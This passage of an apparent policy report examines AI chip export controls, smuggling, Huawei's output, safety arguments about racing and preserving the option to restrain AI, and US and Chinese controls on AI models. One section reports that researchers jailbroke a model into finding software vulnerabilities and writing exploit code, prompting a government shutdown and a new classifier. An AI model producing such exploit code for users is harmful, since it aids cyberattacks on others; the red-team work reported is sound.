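Larger budgets won't determine how strictly the government enforces the controls, since officials also use them in trade talks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares strict enforcement with a policy of bargaining over the controls, and considers something in between more likely. The November rule also raised doubts about BIS's standing inside the government. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan said it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS didn't write.

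### What allies can do under their own laws

American law applies to most AI chips, wherever they are made. Allied governments matter more for controlling chipmaking machines and for investigating companies on their own territory. CSIS found in a 2025 study that these governments can restrict particular products but lack most of the other powers the United States has.

| Power | United States | Allies |
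|---|---|---|
| Add chips or machines to a national control list | Yes | Generally yes |
| Control goods made abroad with domestic technology | Yes | No real equivalent |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | The EU has no such list; those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are narrower |
| Restrict otherwise uncontrolled goods for advanced chipmaking | Yes | Generally only for weapons or military uses |
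| Restrict citizens' work for foreign chipmakers | Yes | Not under export law, though South Korea and Taiwan use other laws |

The EU can't impose chip controls itself. The Netherlands acted under an article of EU law that lets member states control additional goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used a 1949 law. Since the study appeared, Taiwan has used its buyer list more widely, applying it to Huawei and SMIC.

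Export controls that cover only products are easy to get round legally. CSIS gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where the restrictions didn't apply, and Japan had no equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods to stop them.

The delay between announcing controls and enforcing them also matters. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its controls until July and the Netherlands did not until September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

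CSIS attributes such gaps partly to the law and partly to allies' willingness and capacity to enforce the rules. Allies already had the power to restrict exports of chipmaking machines before 2023.

### Whether a leaky control still works

Defenders of the controls argue that they are still useful despite smuggling on this scale, because smuggled chips cost more and take longer to get than chips bought from Nvidia. Grey-market prices support this. Epoch AI says that restricted chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges, and one broker sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million. Buyers wouldn't pay these prices if they could easily get the same chips legally.

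Smuggled chips are also harder to use. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia won't service them and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Many Chinese sellers handle only dozens of chips a month, while a large training run needs thousands of matching ones. But this doesn't apply to the biggest buyers. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that show Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

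A rough calculation suggests that by the end of 2025 the controls had more than halved the supply of Nvidia computing power in China. Nvidia has said that China used to account for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia had supplied about 12 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so at its old share China would have received 2.4 to 3 million. Chinese companies had legally bought about 440,000 from Nvidia, by ChinaTalk's count, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total in China to 1.1 million.

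Adding the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad raises the total to about 2.1 million, a shortfall of only 10 to 30%. The true shortfall could be larger, because some rented chips weren't Nvidia's and Chinese demand might have grown faster than its old share implies. Still, renting seems to have weakened the controls more than smuggling did, and most renting was legal until November 2026. If BIS enforces the new rule well, the rule could reduce China's access to chips more than prosecuting smugglers would.

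China's own factories are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in the first year and 2% in the second. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The disadvantage for the United States is that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money away from Nvidia, which will help Chinese chipmakers improve, and the three companies may not return if Washington relaxes the rules again.

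## Whether denying chips makes AI safer or more dangerous

By the end of 2025 the American controls had probably more than halved the supply of Nvidia computing power inside China. That may have made AI less dangerous, or it may only have moved an advantage from one country to another. A rough way to tell whether an argument about the controls concerns AI risk or national advantage is to swap the countries' names and see if it still holds. The argument that controls allow extra time to test a risky model concerns AI risk, because that time is useful whichever country has it. Keeping Chinese developers on American software helps only Americans, so that argument is about trade. The test doesn't settle every case, because some people particularly fear powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, which is a worry about both harm and power.

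### What a lead could buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the main safety argument for the controls in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that denying chips to China gives democracies a buffer, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully and still get there first. A developer with a year's lead over its rival can stop for three months of tests without falling behind.

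*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, turns this kind of race into a small mathematical model. Suppose two teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Every unit of safety costs a unit of speed. Enmity also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy for its rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's abilities, the most safety the leader can afford is

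safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

In the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety of 0.6. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.6, safety rises to 0.67. If they instead raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5, and a disaster becomes more likely despite the larger lead. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the model can't be used to determine whether the controls help. But it does show how Amodei can be right that a lead allows more caution while critics are right that denying chips fuels a race, since controls can increase both the lead and enmity.

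For a lead to make AI safer, somebody also has to choose to use it to slow down. In September 2026 leaders of AI companies called for slower development for the sake of safety. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that President Trump played this down and insisted that the US keep its lead over China, saying "whoever wins in AI, wins". A week later Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China is behind, so Xi has an obvious reason to want the US to slow down. Still, the US government was trying to protect its lead rather than use it to slow down.

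A later administration might choose differently, and it would have more room to do so with a lead over China. That room is limited because the best public Chinese models are only months behind. American developers also race one another, and export controls don't address that.

### Keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development later if they decided they had to. Barnett's case doesn't depend on who is ahead. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI.

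The restraint Barnett describes would ban training runs above a compute threshold. Governments would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the threshold easier to get round, and verify that other governments were doing the same. The paper lists 15 developments that could make this harder or impossible and rates how reversible each is. A government that refuses inspections can later change its mind, but losing track of chips, or of the factories that make them, is difficult to reverse. Better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to undo.

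Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them, and so wants governments to keep production concentrated. Export controls on chipmaking machines help keep it concentrated. Barnett argues that, at a minimum, governments should let these machines spread only to countries likely to accept verification later.

This is a good safety argument for controlling chipmaking machines but a weaker one for denying China finished chips, because a ban also creates smuggling. An H200 that ByteDance buys under an export licence has a named buyer and a known site, while one bought from a broker may leave no record. Barnett warns that smuggled chips can be invisible to anyone trying to track them. Several hundred thousand smuggled chips had probably reached China by the end of 2025. If governments later want to restrain AI, the ban will have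 left fewer chips in China to control, but more of them will be hard to find. Barnett proposes stricter enforcement and chips that report their own location.

Barnett also cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At any rate in that range, concentrating the factories preserves the option only temporarily. The plan also requires the US and China to trust each other enough to allow inspections of their data centres. Barnett points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But a policy that ruined talks between the US and China would not keep the option open, even if it kept the factories concentrated.

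### Fewer developers and slower armies

If fewer developers can train a dangerous model, there should be less chance that one of them does it carelessly. An agreement should also be easier to reach with fewer parties. But the controls haven't stopped several Chinese developers from staying close to the frontier, and a developer six months behind can still make the same mistake later.

A chip shortage may even spread capable models more widely. A Chinese company without enough chips to serve its users has a reason to publish its model's weights and let others run them. Chinese developers have other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, so the shortage is at most part of the explanation. But publishing a catastrophically dangerous model would cause one of the developments that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse.

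The military argument has a similar gap. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) cites procurement records showing that a university with heavy ties to military research acquired restricted H200s. One such purchase doesn't prove the controls failed, because the university might have bought far more if it could have ordered from Nvidia. The larger problem is that an army may not need many chips, since running a finished model takes far fewer than training one. An army that adapts a published model to read satellite images or plan supplies can probably find enough chips on the grey market.

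Chip controls are more likely to slow military work that needs a lot of computing, such as designing weapons by simulation or running very large numbers of AI agents. Most of the benefit is greater relative military power for the countries imposing the controls. Slowing an army's work reduces the danger from AI itself only if that army would have used its systems recklessly, or if its rival doesn't respond by deploying its own sooner.

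### What Huawei can make without American help

Critics of the controls say that they push China to build its own chips, and that Washington will lose its leverage once China has enough of them. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, is the best test of this claim. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at under 4% of Nvidia's.

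Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and has comparable memory bandwidth. That suits it to running models, but training them on it is harder, partly because Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but it never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

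Memory limits Huawei more than anything else. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 output this way:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-stacked memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

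A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled over 10 million stacks before the December 2024 rule, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Processor supply seems to be less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck.

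With supply short, Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips.

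The controls therefore both help and hinder Huawei. The ban on finished chips gives it customers it would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. Those customers also find faults in its software, and Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which better software attracts more work, which improves the software further. The limits on memory and lithography machines restrict what Huawei can supply. They also push China to develop its own machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect results until after 2030. The objection that controls encourage substitution is strong against the ban on finished chips but fairly weak, for this decade, against the limits on machines and memory.

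The 4% figure is also a better measure of advantage than of danger. If a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output ran as efficiently as H100s with the same total rated computing power, it could do 10²⁶ operations in about a month, at least as many as most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. Ascend chips don't yet run that efficiently, and Huawei built half of the year's units for running models rather than training them. But as the software improves, Chinese chips could be enough to train a dangerous model long before they threaten Nvidia's sales.

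### China's answer to the H200 offer

American officials who favour sales hope to slow this substitution by letting Chinese companies buy good American chips. The January 2026 rule on the H200 tested this idea by allowing such sales, but the Chinese government mostly turned them down.

In July, BIS head Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

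Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Their combined computing power equals about 60% of what Chinese companies held at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled and rented chips. Washington had already relaxed its policy, so it was Beijing that kept most of this computing power out of China.

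Chinese companies still want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Beijing's limits contribute to that shortage, so grey-market prices no longer reflect only how well the American controls are working. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow.

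Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for running models. That is sensible for a government that wants its developers to keep up and Huawei to have customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a push for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. If this policy lasts, relaxing the rules to sell more chips won't restore China's old dependence on American ones.

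### What would have happened without the controls

China wanted its own chip industry well before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund worth about $20 billion, and in 2015 it issued a plan to meet 70% of its chip needs at home by 2025. Huawei launched its first large AI training chip in 2019, and SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips before the first rule on AI chips came out. Some of the urgency came from earlier American measures, such as the 2018 ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE and the restrictions on Huawei from 2019, but the fund predates them.

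China lacked buyers for its own chips. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press, in an interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The government could pay for factories, but it couldn't persuade Alibaba to use a worse chip with worse software while Alibaba could still order Nvidia's. The controls changed what companies bought more than they changed what the government wanted.

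By a rough estimate, China would have had 1.3 to 1.9 million more H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 if it had kept its old share of Nvidia's sales. Huawei's chips added about 700,000. Even if Huawei would have made none of them without the controls, China still had less computing power at home than it would have had without the controls.

Counting the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad shrinks the shortfall in Nvidia chips to between 300,000 and 900,000, and Huawei's 700,000 chips could offset most or all of that. A full offset is unlikely, because Huawei was already making AI chips before 2022 and Chinese companies would have rented some foreign chips even without the controls. The controls probably reduced China's computing power, but by much less than a count of the Nvidia chips in China suggests. BIS has also restricted large-scale renting since November 2026, so the shortfall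 may now grow.

### Retaliation

China's strongest reply has been to restrict minerals. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and optical equipment. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS released its rule on chipmaking machines and memory, China banned exports to the United States of both metals and of antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants.

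Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals are used in the magnets of motors, missiles and wind turbines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, in response to Trump's tariffs rather than to chip controls. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets, and the shortage became an issue in the talks in which the US let Nvidia sell the H20 again.

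In late September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded in October with a rule covering foreign-made goods that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made chips. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, the two governments suspended both measures, initially for a year.

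Magnet shortages affect the safety case for chip controls, even though they are a matter of trade and power rather than AI risk. The controls can reduce danger only while the US keeps them, and China has shown that it can make them hard to keep. If the US makes a concession on the controls in exchange for magnets, it also can't offer that concession again in return for a promise about dangerous AI.

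### Whether the controls prevent an agreement

The United States and China have reached several agreements on AI safety with the chip controls in force, so the controls have not made cooperation impossible. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI safety, in November 2023, and a year later Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May 2026, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody signed anything. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). ABC News describes it as a channel for handling AI-related incidents and adds that the two countries will speed up work on military crisis communications.

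The controls therefore don't rule out every agreement, but these agreements require little of either side. None of them limits which models a country may train or lets inspectors into a data centre, and a country can want a hotline to a rival it deeply mistrusts. The kind of restraint Barnett discusses would require far more of both sides. BIS issued its rule on overseas data centres less than two months after the summit, so whether the channel lasts will also show whether modest cooperation can survive a new restriction.

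The controls could help with an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for safety commitments, as Belfield's proposed chip treaty would. So far, Washington has instead relaxed them in return for magnets, a share of Nvidia's revenue, and influence over which software Chinese developers use.

### Who argues for what, and what they sell

Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest, since China used to provide a fifth or more of its data-centre revenue. Huang argues that the controls turned Chinese competitors into "giants". According to The Wire China, Nvidia also gave the US government a report estimating that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025, far more than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress. Nvidia had a reason to make Huawei look strong, but its estimate was not far above Epoch AI's current figure of 800,000. The chip count was still misleading,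 because each Huawei chip does much less than one of Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that Huawei poses no competitive threat to Nvidia globally. Nvidia's argument is about market share and does not depend on whether AI is dangerous.

In the administration, Lutnick and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, favoured sales to keep Chinese developers on American technology and Huawei small. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted the developers "addicted" to it. By December Sacks was saying that China was turning down American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. The government also stands to collect a 25% tariff on H200s that pass through the United States. These arguments are mostly about trade and power. The safety argument is that Washington could later cut off or monitor a China that depends on American chips, but this works only if China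 agrees to depend on them.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls and attributes SMIC's difficulty in getting past 7 nanometres to the limits on equipment. Another analysis from the Council, summarised by the market research firm TrendForce, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power that year than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. This is a strong argument against the claim that sales would hold China back. However, the analysis is about keeping America's lead, which is relevant to AI risk only if somebody uses that lead to proceed more cautiously.

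Anthropic supports strict controls and also gains from them. Chinese developers offer cheaper models that compete with its own, and every chip sold to China is one that Anthropic or its cloud providers can't buy. But it gave up some revenue in September 2025 when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership. Amodei's reasons for supporting controls include risk and power. In a January 2025 essay, written after DeepSeek released R1, he suggested that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one because AI can help to build better AI. This fits badly with the later argument about a buffer, because a country that slows down to be careful uses up its lead, and making the lead permanent requires going as fast as possible.

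*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, predicts that controls on their own will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because of smuggling, better algorithms and the growing importance of getting AI into wide use. One of its main examples, DeepSeek, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company trained its best-known model on Nvidia chips it had bought legally. Chatham House would keep the controls and add compute thresholds, checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud, and limits on what those users can ask the models to do. These additions address the danger from AI more directly than a chip ban does, though the comment presents them mainly as ways to make restrictions on adversaries harder to evade.

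Alvin Graylin, a former executive at the electronics company HTC, and the policy analyst Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that neither the United States nor China can win an AI arms race, and that the two should work together against shared dangers, such as misuse by terrorists or criminals. Of all these positions, theirs holds up best when the countries' names are swapped. It also depends the most on Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing and Washington have reached only modest agreements so far.

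## When export controls apply to AI models themselves

A country that can't buy enough AI chips can still get advanced AI by copying the weights of someone else's model or using it over the internet. Governments have begun to control these routes too. In January 2025 the Biden administration limited exports of both chips and weights in a single rule, which BIS never enforced. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. In October 2026 China published a draft list of AI technologies that companies could export only with a licence, or not at all.

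### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes the rule as a break with earlier practice because it required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and treated some countries more generously than others.

Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. BIS kept its strict policy for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Most of the world, including India, Poland and Switzerland, fell in between, and BIS capped each of these countries at 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count toward the cap. Large cloud companies could get a separate authorisation if they kept at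 least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries.

The caps allowed some large training runs. A country that put all 50,000 chips into one data centre could have done 10²⁶ operations in about two months, at the efficiency of a well-run training job, but it would have had few chips left for anything else.

The other half of the rule created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights secret. The developer could still copy the weights to an American or allied company's data centre in an allied country, but most other transfers needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse.

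An American company that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to sell a copy of the weights to a bank in Brazil, but not to let the bank use the model over the internet or to publish the weights for anyone to download. Publication was exempt because American export law generally doesn't cover publicly available information.

Putting chips and weights in one rule made sense, because a buyer refused one could look for the other.

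When the rule came out, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, criticised it for pressing other countries to choose between the United States and China. ITIF argued that many would choose whichever offered steady access to AI. At that point, only the United States was threatening to cut anyone off. The objection is strongest for countries in the middle group. Poland, for example, belongs to NATO, and a Polish company planning a data centre could fairly object that it faced a national cap when a German company didn't.

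The Trump administration reached a similar conclusion. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were to begin, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). It also complained that the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status, an objection close to ITIF's. Dropping the rule removed the control on model weights along with the caps, although most of the public argument had been about chips.

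The threshold for weights in entry 4E091 would have become outdated anyway, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train and would not have been covered.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

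Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter required Anthropic, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It was an is-informed letter, the instrument the government had used a year earlier to stop sales of Nvidia's H20.

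The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls on models. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export-control expert who said that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power.

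The stated reason was this risk of diversion. The letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

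*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts former White House adviser David Sacks's description of the government's case, which was that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later ran the same exploit task on eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

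Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, a licence requirement could not have kept this ability from Chinese intelligence, because a Chinese model already had it. The government's worry makes more sense if officials feared that the jailbreak would lead to others that exposed more of Mythos 5's abilities.

### From shutdown to withdrawal

Anthropic cut off Americans, which the letter did not require, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who could have included people it needed to repair the safeguards.

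Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, complained to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that Canadians could not use the models while the chips used to make them could go freely to China through loopholes. He overstated how freely the chips moved, since sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence. But a Chinese company could legally rent thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia when a Canadian programmer could not use Fable 5 even for routine work.

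On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main provision, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

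For four days, the government allowed Mythos 5 but blocked Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes some sense because the government had approved each user of Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised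 to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to supply staff and computing power for testing.

No published rule required any of this. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reports. His answer supports McGuire's earlier conclusion that the voluntary scheme was in effect mandatory.

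### Whether using a model over a network is an export

A company exports an item when it sends the item out of the country. It makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving it, the rules work like this:

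- A Canadian on a work visa who uses the model at Anthropic's office in San Francisco receives a deemed export to Canada.
- A Canadian colleague with a green card doesn't.
- A Canadian who uses the model from Toronto receives an ordinary export.

The dispute is over whether using a model remotely counts as an export. When a user sends Fable 5 a prompt, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back text, but the weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release", because BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology doesn't count unless it reveals the technology. Using Fable 5 doesn't reveal its weights, design or source code.

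BIS's old view that remote use of computing power is not an export also counts against the letter. Mayer Brown notes that BIS still had the advisory opinions stating this view on its website at the end of June.

Commerce could respond by citing distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Enough use can then transfer part of what the model has learned, and American developers do accuse Chinese ones of this. But the Harvard essay cites an awkward precedent, which is that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Object code is the form of software that a computer runs, and people can't easily read it. A skilled engineer can still sometimes work back from it to the source code that programmers wrote. It would be strange to count slow, partial extraction for models but not for ordinary software.

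Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, based on the model's answers. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 tells a foreign user how to build one, the answer could be a controlled export. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. The argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters can't separate those answers from the rest, which was the factual point in dispute. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

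Model weights are the easiest thing to bring under export law, as Rozenshtein says. But a control on weights would mostly affect foreign engineers inside Anthropic and wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. So the part of the order with the strongest legal basis probably did the least for security.

Another difficulty is that the military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Commerce used it to require licences for the citizens of every foreign country. One possible defence, that a Russian agent can pose as a Dane, would justify worldwide licences for nearly anything.

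The House passed the Remote Access Security Act to let BIS control remote use, which also suggests that BIS does not already have this power. The bill is not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. BIS's November rule on data centres abroad also suggests that it lacks the power, because the rule left the bureau's old position on cloud services in place.

Under the existing text, Anthropic's critics in government had the weaker legal case for cutting off ordinary users, though a court may never confirm this. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which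 removed that harm and gave the government an argument for ending the case without a ruling.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Exporters already have to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, a requirement that lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

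The draft would ban some exports outright. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that these include agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, AI systems that write and modify malicious code, and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Exporters would need a licence for models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities.

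A parameter count measures a model's size better than its ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is over the limit, though it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters that used them all would do 14 times as much arithmetic per token and still be under the limit, but the test for world-leading capabilities might cover it.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) notes that the draft also restricts technology for designing AI chips with stacked or closely joined parts, so it covers both hardware and models, like the AI Diffusion Rule. But the United States limits chips that other countries want to buy, while China is limiting the knowledge of how to design them.

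A ministry spokesperson explained to the state news agency Xinhua how to tell whether a Chinese company is exporting a model. What matters is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to use a restricted Chinese model:

- If the bank uses it through the developer's website or programming interface, the developer needs no licence.
- If the developer installs the model on the bank's own servers, it needs one.
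- If the developer installs it in its own cloud in Germany, it needs a licence but can get one automatically.

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic would have required a licence in all of these cases. China's draft is closer to traditional export law because it applies to the weights rather than to how the model is used. That also suits Chinese developers, who can keep selling access abroad. The policy may not last, however. In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story.

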